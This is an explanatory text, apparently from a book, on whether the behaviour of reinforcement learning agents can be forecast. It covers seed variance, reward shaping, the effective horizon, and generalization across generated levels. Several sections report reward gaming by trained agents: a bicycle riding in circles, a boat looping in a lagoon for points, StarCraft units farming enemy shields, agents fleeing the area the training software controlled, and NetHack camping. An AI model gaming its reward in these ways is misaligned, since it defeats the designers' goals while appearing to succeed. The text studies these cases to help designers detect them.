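Even two runs of the same method can end in different behavior if their random seeds differ. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and in deep reinforcement learning it determines the network's starting weights, the exploratory moves, and which past experiences the network trains on next. *GzDRL* (2026) repeated a simulated hovering task five times with the same seed, and all five runs produced identical networks. With five different seeds, no two networks were the same, and the standard deviation of their final returns was 7% of the mean.

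The random seed can also determine which of several equally good policies an agent learns. A DQN agent rarely estimates exactly the same value for two equally good actions. Small errors left over from its starting weights and experience make one estimate slightly higher, and the agent then takes that action every time.

REINFORCE also tends to settle on one of the actions. It raises the probability of each action it takes in proportion to the return that follows. If two actions always earn the same return, taking either one makes it more likely. These changes cancel out on average, but nothing pulls the probabilities back toward an even split. They drift at random, quickly near 50% and very slowly near 0% or 100%, so they spend most of their time close to one extreme.

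Charniak measured how strongly agents on the 7 by 7 grids preferred one of two equally good moves by taking the difference between the moves' probabilities. This difference is 0 for an even split and 1 if the agent always makes the same choice. The average was between 0.70 and 0.81. Adding a term to the training objective that favors varied choices lowered it only to between 0.54 and 0.67. A forecaster can therefore expect such an agent to have a strong preference at a tie, but can't tell from the task which move it will prefer.

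Robots with many joints have far more ways to earn a similar return. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two strong methods on 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. Returns were high, but the policies differed greatly from run to run. In three runs of one method, a simulated cheetah learned to set off with a small hop in one, at a walk in another, and with a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump in the third.

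Such differences matter when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some policies for inserting a peg learned to turn it by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This worked in simulation, but it needed precise timing and tended to fail on a real robot. The researchers therefore trained several policies with different seeds and kept the one that succeeded most often when they added noise to its actions.

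### How much do results vary between seeds?

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) did 20 runs, each with a different random seed, on each of eight simulated robot tasks to find out how many runs a reliable average needs. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score. This fell to ±40% with three runs and ±22% with five. With ten, it ranged from about ±5% on the easiest tasks to ±30% on the hardest. On two tasks, three runs happened to agree closely but the next 17 gave different results, so a few matching runs are weak evidence that a task has only one outcome.

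*What Broke & Why* (November 2026) studied reinforcement learning on pretrained models and measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 runs of each method, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 99.

In *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), the success rates of agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded data vary across seeds at least as much as those in *What Broke & Why*. The average variances for four environments are between 0.0025 and 0.0043, which correspond to standard deviations of about 5 to 7 percentage points. The paper describes this variance as "small across the board." It is small compared with the differences between training settings that the paper studies, but large for someone trying to detect a 2-point improvement.

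The choice of seed can matter more than the choice of reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward functions with three seeds each, and its measure of the agents' behavior varied more between runs than between the two rewards. For one of the rewards, the measured effect was positive in two runs and negative in the third. With only one run of each, a researcher could easily have mistaken variation between seeds for an effect of the reward.

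### Training agents to be predictable

Hussing and colleagues developed a training method that makes separate runs more alike. Each agent has two networks that estimate the value of its actions, and it acts more randomly wherever their estimates differ. This keeps the runs close to the uniformly random policy they all start from until the value estimates become reliable. The method reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold, and with a well-chosen setting it did so without lowering the final return. The strongest settings lowered the return by about 5% with one base method and by more than 10% with the other. Agents also took longer to learn.

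An individual agent can also be hard to predict from one moment to the next. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, address this by penalizing the entropy rate of an agent's trajectory. This is the average uncertainty about the next state for an observer who knows the policy, the dynamics and the states so far. The agent maximizes

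E[Σ γᵗRₜ] − k × h

where the first term is the usual expected return, h is the entropy rate, and k sets the weight of the penalty.

The entropy rate depends on the whole policy, so the agent can't observe it as a reward at each step. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore substitute a quantity that depends only on the current state x and action u:

s(x, u) = −Σ P(y | x, u) × ln P(y | x, u)

The sum runs over the possible next states y. A step on the rabbit's slippery floor, which fails one time in five, scores about 0.50, while a step on dry ground scores 0. The researchers prove that if a policy makes no random choices and minimizes the average of s, it also minimizes the true entropy rate. The agent learns a model of the dynamics and estimates s from the model's prediction errors. It then trains with a modified PPO that weighs this estimate against the reward.

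The penalty steers agents away from places where chance or other agents make the next state uncertain. When the dynamics involve no chance, every action has an s of 0, so the penalty can't select among equally good policies. On the cliff, for example, it would not favor either path.

In tests with simulated walking robots, the penalized agents' movements varied much less and covered a smaller range of positions and angles. In a highway simulation with other cars, the agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. With k at 1, the entropy rate fell from −0.88 to −1.51 (it can be negative when states are continuous). Average total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9 because episodes lasted longer, but reward per time step fell by about 9% because the task rewards driving fast.

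The drop in reward was larger at a roundabout. The agents learned to drive through it at a constant high speed, because it was the main source of uncertainty and they could reduce that uncertainty by leaving sooner. In the test with the lowest entropy rate, average total reward was about 18, compared with about 29 for ordinary PPO.

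## Does a dense reward make behavior easier to foresee?

Dense rewards make an agent more likely to find the optimal policy a forecaster has calculated. If an agent searching a large grid for a single carrot also earns a small reward for each step toward it, the agent learns which way to go from its first few moves.

The method is called shaping and comes from animal training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. A trainer who rewards only the finished task may never get to give a reward, so the trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for each further step. A trainer can adjust these rewards along the way, but the designer of a learning agent usually writes them into the code beforehand, which makes them part of the specification. The agent then maximizes the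 total of the original and added rewards, and the best way to do that may not involve reaching the carrot.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for a step from s to s′:

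F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ close to 1, a step to a state with a clearly higher potential earns a bonus, and a step back costs about as much. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of these extras is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as do γ²Φ(s₂) and the later terms, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to 0 if γ is below 1. The extra rewards therefore change the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

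The corridor with two exits shows this cancellation. Suppose each cell's potential is its number, the exits have a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. An agent that walks right from cell 2 collects extra rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, then loses 6 as it leaves. An agent that walks left gets −1.1 and then −1. After discounting, both totals are exactly −2, so the return for going right falls from 1.97 to −0.03, the return for going left falls from 0.9 to −1.1, and going right is still better by the same margin.

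Giving an exit a nonzero potential can change which way the best agent goes. Suppose the designer continues the numbering and gives the right exit a potential of 7. With γ at 0.6, the best agent used to go left from cell 2, because going left returned 0.6 and going right returned 0.39. The exit's potential adds 0.54 to the return for going right, so the best agent now goes right.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the theorem, shows that a potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). The gaps between action values therefore don't change, and near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. Ties also remain, so no potential can make one of the 70 shortest paths across the empty 5 by 5 grid better than the others.

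The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. With it, value iteration that starts from zero already has the correct values, but the designer would have to solve the task first to find that potential. A rough estimate can still help. In one of Ng and colleagues' gridworlds, a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent that heads for the goal makes about 0.8 cells of progress per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

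In effect, a potential only changes the agent's initial value estimates. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. A bad potential can waste a lot of exploration, as Parr points out, but the best policy remains the same. A real agent may still learn a different policy, because its initial estimates can influence how it breaks ties and how much it learns before training stops.

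Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. Such a reward may be harmless in the task at hand, but nobody can tell from the reward alone.

### When going back and forth beats finishing

Klassen's example of a harmful bonus is a row of four cells with a goal at the right-hand end. Each step between cells gives a reward of −1, the step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To help the agent learn, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step to the right between cells. Such a step then gives 2, while a step to the left still gives −1, so each trip back and forth gives a net reward of 1. Walking straight to the goal from the leftmost cell gives a return of 106. An agent that keeps moving back and forth without entering the goal can exceed that total, and its return keeps growing.

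The outcome depends on the size of the bonus, b, and on the discount factor. An agent next to the goal can take the 100 now, or go left and right once before taking it, which is worth −1 + γ(b − 1) + 100γ². If the detour is better once, it is better every time, and the agent never finishes. The two options are equal at these values:

| Discount factor γ | Bonus above which the best agent never finishes |
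|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.02 |
| 0.999 | 2.20 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 2 |

A bonus of 3 is therefore harmless at 0.99 and ruinous at 0.999, with the switch at about 0.995.

A deadline changes the behavior again. Suppose there is no discounting, the bonus is 3, and the episode lasts 1,000 steps. An agent that can see the clock should make 498 trips back and forth and then walk to the goal just in time, for a return of 604. Someone who checks only whether the agent reaches the goal will miss the trips. If the agent can't see the clock and must use one fixed move per cell, finishing is best in short episodes. The shortest episode in which never finishing is better lasts 205 steps.

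Subtracting 3 from the reward for every step to the left fixes this by turning the bonus into a difference of potentials. A trip back and forth then has a total reward of −2, as it did originally. Parr says that in undiscounted tasks, the extra rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero. He notes that designers of discounted tasks sometimes leave γ out of the formula for the extra reward. This adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the reward at every step, which slightly favors staying where the potential is high.

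### A bicycle, a boat and a shield

The standard example of a harmful bonus is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), where an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, as Klassen quotes them, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. On a circle with a radius of 30 meters, it is rewarded for getting 60 meters closer to a distant goal on one half of each lap and is not punished for riding away on the other half. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that were not based on a potential.

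Sometimes the misleading reward comes with the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than anyone could by completing the course normally.

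The circling depended on the course as well as the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have gone in circles if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the course had no lagoon. The designers expected a race based on the reward, but the targets' reappearance was part of the environment's dynamics.

The same combination caused trouble in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The agents' aim is to win, but by default they also earn rewards for damage and kills. *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (2024) lists the bonuses, before scaling, as 10 points per kill and 200 for killing every enemy.

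Some enemy units have shields that recover when nobody is damaging them. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents repeatedly let these units recover and damaged them again, instead of killing them when they could. As a rough calculation, suppose the last enemy is one hit from death and its shield can regain 50 points. Killing it now earns about 210. Letting the shield recover and breaking it again before the kill earns about 260, but later. With γ at 0.99, waiting is better if the whole cycle takes no more than 21 steps, and the comparison is the same after each cycle.

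A sparse reward did not prevent surprises either. The benchmark's sparse option gives only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so there are no damage points to collect. Jakob Foerster, another researcher on the project, recalled early experiments without shaping where rewards rose and training seemed to be going well. The agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's own program, a fairly competent player, then took over and fought the battle. The reward matched the designers' goal, but they had misunderstood the environment's dynamics.

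### Camping in NetHack

The dungeon game NetHack is a more complicated case. The player has to descend through about 50 randomly generated levels, fetch an amulet and climb back out. This happens too rarely to serve as a training reward, so researchers usually use the game's score, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition learned to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters there.

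*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the organizers' report, also describes agents that stayed near the top of the dungeon, but people had programmed some of this behavior. The overall winner, AutoAscend, was a hand-written program that stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then descended quickly (*Playing NetHack with LLMs*, 2024). RAPH, the best entry in the neural-network category, also showed signs of staying on the first level. It used a trained network only for fighting, while hand-written rules controlled its exploration. So at least some entrants knew the game and the scoring well enough to arrive at camping without training an agent to find it.

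Camping near the entrance was also not the best way to get a high score. Hambro and colleagues put the average score of a human run that ends in ascension at 6.98 million, while AutoAscend's median was 5,300. A perfect score-maximizer would almost certainly not have camped. Camping suits a weak player who would soon die further down, and human players also delay the descent to build up strength. The behavior therefore reflected the player's own limits, which Simon would call limits of the inner system.

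The same kind of reward had led to different behavior a year earlier. In *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), agents trained on the score explored much of the early game, and those playing as monks reached dungeon level 5.4 on average. The competition gave entrants more reasons for caution. It assigned characters of every type, including weak ones, and since nobody ascended, it ranked entries by their median score. It also limited evaluation time, and some agents quit once they had enough points. RAPH quit 46% of its games, which a forecaster who knew only the rules of NetHack would have had no reason to expect.

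Researchers still train agents on the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains language-model agents this way but reports progress separately, because a higher score doesn't always bring an agent closer to winning.

### Would an exact solver have shown it in advance?

For Klassen's row of cells, value iteration reveals the problem immediately. In the bicycle, boat and shield cases, the specification also implied that some endless loop was better than finishing, or at least worth a long delay, but nobody had computed this.

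A full computation would often have been too large to carry out. In a StarCraft battle with eight agents against nine enemies, each agent has up to 14 actions, so there can be about 1.5 billion combinations at every step. For the bicycle, a solver would have to track seven variables: the lean angle, the handlebar angle, how fast each is changing, the heading, and the two position coordinates. Dividing each variable into 20 intervals gives 1.28 billion states.

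Much smaller models would have revealed the loops. If we ignore balance, the bicycle has only a heading and a position, which gives 8,000 states at the same resolution. One attacker and one enemy with 50 points of shield and 100 of health give about 5,000 combinations, plus a timer for the shield. The hard part is knowing which variables to keep. A forecaster who thinks to include shield recovery has already found most of the problem and has little need for the solver.

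Even a correct solution might not have predicted what the agents actually did. Suppose the bicycle's reward was proportional to the distance gained toward a faraway goal, with no penalty for riding away from it. Every circle then earns the same amount per meter ridden, 1/π or about 0.32, so the reward doesn't favor any particular radius. A long, narrow oval earns more, almost 0.5 per meter. An exact solution would have shown Randløv and Alstrøm that their agent had no reason to reach the goal, but it would not necessarily have predicted circles. Similarly, the lagoon in CoastRunners was a better place to score than the finish line, but nobody knows whether it was the best.

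Designers can look for such loops without solving the task. In CoastRunners, they could have compared the points per minute from any cluster of reappearing targets with those from a normal race. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox, Allievi and colleagues, presents eight simple checks for flaws in reward functions and applies them to rewards from earlier research on self-driving cars, nearly all of which had flaws.

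## Can one compute beforehand whether a learning agent will solve a task?

A forecaster with the full table of a task can compute its best policy, but a learning agent has to find it, usually starting from random moves. In the worst case, this is infeasible for long tasks. Suppose a task lasts T steps with A possible actions at each, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward. The agent must try about half of the Aᵀ possible sequences to have an even chance of finding that one. With 4 actions, that is about 524,000 episodes for a 10-step task and 6 × 10²⁹ for a 50-step task.

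Deep reinforcement learning nevertheless solves many tasks of that length. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a property that separates these tasks from the ones it fails to solve, and found a good candidate in the returns of an agent that acts at random and never learns.

### What random play reveals

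For any state and action, we can compute the action's random-play value, which is the expected return from taking the action once and then choosing every later action at random. In about two-thirds of the tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, an agent that always takes the action with the highest random-play value is optimal. The random-play values can be far below the returns from optimal play, as long as the best action has the highest value.

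The corridor with two exits shows when this works and when it fails. Without discounting, a random agent gets 1.86 on average from cell 3 and 1.29 from cell 1, so an agent in cell 2 correctly prefers to go right. With γ at 0.9, a random agent takes so long to reach the far exit that discounting removes most of the large reward. Going left from cell 2 now has a random-play value of 0.74 and going right only 0.68, so the greedy agent leaves by the left exit and gets a return of 0.9 instead of the 1.97 it could have had.

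The agent avoids this mistake if it plans enough steps before the random play begins. With two planned steps, going left twice still has the higher value, 0.90 compared with 0.78. With three, the agent can reach cell 5 before the random play begins. That plan is worth 1.01, so the agent correctly starts by going right. Three planned steps are enough even though the large reward is five steps away.

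### From GORP to the effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into a simple learning algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It needs no table, only a task without chance that it can restart from the same state. It has two settings, the number of planned steps k and the number of repetitions m:

1. For the first time step, list all Aᵏ sequences of k actions.
2. For each sequence, run m episodes. In each one, repeat the actions already chosen for earlier time steps, then perform the sequence, then act at random until the end.
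3. Average the m returns for each sequence.
4. Find the sequence with the highest average and keep only its first action, as the agent's choice for this time step.
5. Move to the next time step and repeat, until all T actions are settled.

GORP runs Aᵏm episodes of T steps for each of the T choices, so it takes T²Aᵏm steps in total. Let mₖ be the smallest m that gives it at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy with k planned steps. The effective horizon H is then the smallest value, over all k, of

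Hₖ = k + log_A(mₖ)

With the best settings, GORP therefore needs T²Aᴴ steps. With four actions, for example, one planned step and 16 repetitions give an H of 1 + 2 = 3, and two planned steps and 4 repetitions give 2 + 1 = 3. H can't exceed T, because planning all T steps means trying every action sequence once.

Finding mₖ exactly would mean running GORP many times, so Laidlaw and colleagues also proved upper bounds on H. If no reward is negative and k planned steps are enough to reveal the best actions, then

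Hₖ ≤ k + max log_A(Q × V / Δ²) + log_A(6 ln(2TAᵏ))

Here Q is an action's value with k planned steps followed by random play, V is the best possible return from that state, and Δ is the gap between the best action's Q and the next best. The maximum covers all actions in the states an optimal agent visits. Δ is related to the action gap, but it measures how clearly the best action stands out in random play. When Δ is small compared with the rewards at stake, GORP needs many repetitions to detect it.

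### Sparse, dense and delayed rewards

Consider three versions of a task with 10 steps and 4 actions. Each step has one correct action, and a mistake can't be undone.

In the sparse version, the agent gets a reward of 1 only if all 10 actions are correct. After a correct first action, a random agent has a 1 in 4⁹ chance of getting the other nine right, so Q and Δ are both about 0.000004 and V is 1. The main terms of the bound add up to 1 + 9 = 10, so the effective horizon is about as long as the task. GORP needs roughly 100 million steps, more than trying sequences blindly would take.

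In the dense version, each correct action earns 1 until the first mistake. The bound on H now grows only with the logarithm of T, and the true value is even lower. A correct action always earns at least 1 more than a wrong one, so GORP needs only one episode per action. This makes H exactly 1, and 400 steps are enough.

In the delayed version, the agent earns the same total but receives it all at the end. H is still 1, because GORP compares the returns of whole episodes, which don't depend on when rewards arrive. The sparse version is hard because an agent that gets nine of ten actions right earns nothing.

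Laidlaw and colleagues also worked out a bound for the first 50 steps, or 25 seconds, of Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The game has three actions and H is at most 10.2, so GORP needs at most about 180 million steps, compared with more than 10²⁵ in the worst case for a task of that size. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

### The test on 155 tasks

To test whether H predicts the success of PPO and DQN, which work quite differently from GORP, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic tasks. Of these, 67 come from Atari games, 55 from Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games, and 33 from MiniGrid, a collection of gridworlds. Each Procgen level counts as a separate task. A program tried every action in every reachable state to produce complete tables, which range from tens of states to tens of millions. The researchers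 cut the tasks off after 10 to 200 steps to keep the tables manageable.

They then trained PPO and DQN on each task for up to 5 million steps, with five seeds and two settings of the most sensitive training parameter. An algorithm solved a task if it reached the best possible return. PPO solved 95 tasks and DQN solved 117. The table compares PPO's results with the simplest forecast, which asks only whether it is optimal to act greedily on the random-play values:

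| Greedy on random play is optimal? | PPO solved the task | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks in the first row and 29% of those in the second. The simple forecast is right for 75% of the tasks, compared with 61% for always predicting success. The 15 exceptions in the second row are fairly easy to explain, because PPO doesn't stop after one improvement on random play. In the corridor with γ at 0.9, the greedy agent already goes right from cell 3 onward. If it re-evaluates cell 2 based on that behavior, it will go right from there too.

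The effective horizon gives a finer forecast, since T²Aᴴ estimates how many steps training will take. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this estimate with four older ones. The rank correlations in the next table cover only the tasks the algorithm solved. The accuracy is the share of all 155 tasks that a cutoff on the estimate correctly classifies as solved or unsolved.

| Basis of the estimate | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DQN |
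|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and task length only | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% | 76% |
| States × actions × task length | 0.26 | 0.31 | 67% | 77% |
| Random episodes needed to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 72% | 85% |
| Steps of planning needed if later rewards are ignored | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% | 86% |

The number of steps PPO takes correlates at 0.77 with the number DQN takes. The effective horizon predicts each algorithm's number of steps about as well as the other algorithm's number does, which is about as well as one could hope for.

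The accuracy figures are less impressive for DQN, because always predicting success would be right for 75% of the tasks and two of the older estimates reach 85%. The researchers also picked the best cutoff for each estimate after seeing the results, so accuracy on new tasks would probably be somewhat lower. The forecasts are rough in absolute terms, with half of them off by a factor of more than 31 for PPO and more than 67 for DQN.

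### A small state space is a poor predictor

The number of states largely determines how long an exact solver takes but has little to do with a learning agent's training time. Two MiniGrid tasks in BRIDGE have 85 states each. In one, walls block the way to the goal, and both PPO and DQN solved it. The other has lava in place of the walls, and neither algorithm solved it within 5 million steps. A random agent that bumps into a wall can carry on, but a step into lava ends the episode, so random play reaches the goal much less often in the lava task. The bound on H is about 6.9 with walls and 10.4 with lava, whereas estimates based on the number of states or on planning steps are the same for both tasks.

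A task with a large state space can also be easy. One level of Jumper, a Procgen game, has 1.38 million states, and random play would need about 10¹⁹ episodes to try everything in it. PPO and DQN both solved it within 26,000 steps, so they can't have seen more than 2% of the states. The level's bound on H is only 2.4. Neither algorithm solved a maze level that has only 1,460 states but a bound of 14.2.

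Theoretical guarantees still depend on the number of states because they have to cover the hardest task of a given size. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) lists the standard lower bound for discounted tasks, which is proportional to

S × A / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

where S is the number of states and ε is the error one is willing to accept. Some tasks of each size do need that many samples, but the formula doesn't tell a forecaster whether the task at hand is one of them.

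### Predicting the effect of a bonus or a head start

If H reflects how hard a task is for a learner, it should fall when a designer adds a helpful bonus. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the 33 MiniGrid tasks by adding potential-based rewards, which leave the best policy unchanged. The potentials were the negative distance to the goal, the number of open doors, and the number of objects the agent had picked up. They then compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change.

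They report that the effective horizon predicted the change well for both PPO and DQN. The older estimate based on planning steps partly predicted it for DQN but did worse for PPO. The other three estimates don't depend on rewards, so they predict no change. But no estimate had a correlation above 0.70 with the observed changes, so the effect of a bonus seems harder to predict than the difficulty of the task.

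The comparison was also limited to tasks that the algorithm solved both with and without the bonus. It therefore didn't test how well H predicts the cases a designer would care about most, in which the algorithm can solve a task only with the bonus.

The policy a learner starts from also affects its training time. On 82 tasks, PPO started from a policy trained on human play or on other levels of the same game. The effective horizon, recomputed with this policy in place of random play, again accurately predicted the change in training time. A forecaster therefore has to know how the agent will behave at the start of training, which the task specification doesn't include.

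### Adding chance

GORP learns a fixed list of actions, which is useless if the same actions can lead to different states. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replaced it with an algorithm called SQIRL, short for "shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning". For each time step, it does the following:

1. It runs m episodes, using the policy already learned for earlier time steps and acting at random from then on.
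2. It trains a neural network on these episodes to predict the return of random play from any state and action.
3. It applies k − 1 rounds of value iteration to the network's predictions, which takes the place of trying every sequence of k actions.
4. It fixes the greedy policy for this time step and moves on to the next.

The network can estimate values for states it has never seen, so SQIRL doesn't have to return to exactly the same state. The effective horizon also gets a new definition that doesn't refer to an algorithm:

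H̄ₖ = k + log_A(1/Δₖ²)

Here Δₖ is the smallest gap between the best and next-best action after k − 1 rounds of value iteration on the random-play values, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For example, with 10 actions, k = 1 and Δₖ = 0.1, H̄ₖ is 3. The number of steps SQIRL needs grows exponentially with H̄ₖ but only polynomially with T.

The researchers modified 155 tasks by adding a 25% chance at every step that the environment repeats the agent's previous action. In more than half of these tasks, acting greedily on the random-play values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. PPO solved 96 of the tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP only 26. The added chance hardly changed how many tasks PPO solved but reduced DQN's total by about a third, although the two studies measured success slightly differently.

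SQIRL's training times had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, compared with 0.48 between PPO's and DQN's. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed.

This is good evidence that PPO often succeeds for the same reason as SQIRL, but it isn't a forecast. The researchers searched for the best k and m separately for each task, which meant training SQIRL many times, and one could have trained PPO in that time instead.

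### Tests and rivals from 2025 and 2026

The most direct challenge comes from Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*. They trained DQN on variants of four tasks: a simple grid, a frozen lake with holes, and versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout. The agent saw either an image or a list of numbers that described the same state. They then tried to predict DQN's regret, which is the total return it lost during training by not acting optimally, from three measures:

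- the effective horizon
- the gaps between the values of the best action and the others
- the diameter, which is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, for an agent that takes the quickest route

A single linear formula with all three measures explained 9% of the variation in regret, even though it also included the type of task and whether the agent saw images. Separate formulas explained 60% for agents that saw numbers and 30% for those that saw images. Images made learning harder in the simple grid and easier in Freeway and Breakout. On the frozen lake, which has fewer than 100 states, a learner with a table of values did well, but DQN with images never found the best policy.

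These results don't overturn BRIDGE's, because the study covered only four types of task, gave DQN just 50,000 steps on the small ones, and looked for a linear relationship, where Laidlaw and colleagues had mostly compared rankings. Formulas for a single type of task also did better, explaining between 42% and 96% of the variation, though a good fit is easier to get with few variants of each task. But the study does identify a limit of any measure computed from an MDP's table. The table is the same whether the agent sees coordinates or pixels, and these can be very different problems for a neural network.

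Other researchers have tried to measure difficulty without a table. Two measures, policy information capacity (PIC) and policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), are calculated by running thousands of untrained networks with random weights. PIC measures how much knowing a network's weights reduces uncertainty about its return, and POIC measures how much it reduces uncertainty about whether the network acts optimally. A high value should mean an easy task.

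*Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested both measures, PIC and POIC, on simulated robot arms that reach for a target. An arm with two joints is harder to control than an arm with one, and training a standard learning method confirmed this. PIC, however, ranked the two-joint arm as the easiest of the three arms when rewards were dense. POIC rated the two-joint arm as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones, although the learning method couldn't solve the sparse version without extra help. Both measures did rank the three arms correctly when rewards were sparse.

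GORP also relies on random behavior, but it picks one good action at a time and then samples again from the new position, whereas PIC and POIC sample whole networks only once. Nkhumise and colleagues suggest this is part of the problem, because training shifts an agent toward better policies that random weights almost never produce.

Theorists have also proposed more general measures, but Conserva and colleagues explain that these have little practical use so far. The eluder dimension can be exponentially large even for a shallow neural network, so by that measure every common task would be practically impossible. The decision-estimation coefficient is too hard to compute.

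### What the forecast leaves out

The effective horizon, H, takes a lot of computation to find. Building and analyzing the tables in BRIDGE took up to five days per task on as many as 128 processor threads, while training PPO or DQN generally took two to eight hours. Anyone with such a table can also solve the task exactly, so H is useful mainly for understanding learners. Exact values are not easy to get even from small tables. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) used random tasks with at most 122 states and still had to estimate H.

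H also doesn't account for generalization, because GORP learns each time step separately. In the first 30 steps of Pong, GORP took more than 80 million steps to find the best policy, while PPO and DQN took fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that once the networks had learned to hit the ball, they reused the skill in every rally.

"Solved" is also a strict standard. In a 100-step version of Freeway, PPO and DQN both scored 12 of the 13 possible points, which counts as a failure, as does their score of 0 out of 10 in the maze. A forecaster who wants to know the return needs more than a prediction of success or failure.

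H also doesn't describe what the agent will do. We can't infer from a low H how the agent will break ties, and a high H is even less informative. In another example from Laidlaw and colleagues, one first action earns 0.75 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another leads to a reward of 1 only if every later action is also correct. An agent has to plan all T steps before the second option looks better. The random-play values are a better guide than H here, since they suggest that the agent will take the 0.75. If we removed that reward, H would still be about T, but the agent would have no reason to prefer any action and would probably keep wandering.

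## What happens to the forecast when levels are generated at random?

The effective horizon is calculated for each level of a game as a separate task, but researchers usually train one agent on many levels and test it on others. To get enough levels, they write a program called a generator. As *DiscoGen* (2026) explains, a small number of configuration variables define each level. Once these are set, the level is an ordinary MDP that a forecaster can solve. The generator also gives each level a probability, so the task becomes a distribution over levels.

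Even a short generator can produce a huge number of levels. Suppose a rabbit starts in the corner of a 5 by 5 grid, and the generator puts a carrot in one of the other 24 cells and walls in five of the remaining 23. There are 807,576 possible levels. A rabbit that sees the whole grid and always takes a shortest path to the carrot is optimal in all of them. But if it trains on only 200 levels, it can do equally well on those levels by memorizing 200 routes. We can't tell from the training levels which of these policies it will learn, and the two could behave very differently in the other 807,376 levels.

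### How many levels does an agent need?

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game they created. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only reward, and the character dies if it hits an obstacle or monster. They trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. They did the same with random square mazes, 3 to 25 cells wide, in which the agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch around it.

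The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved:

| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new | Mazes, training | Mazes, new |
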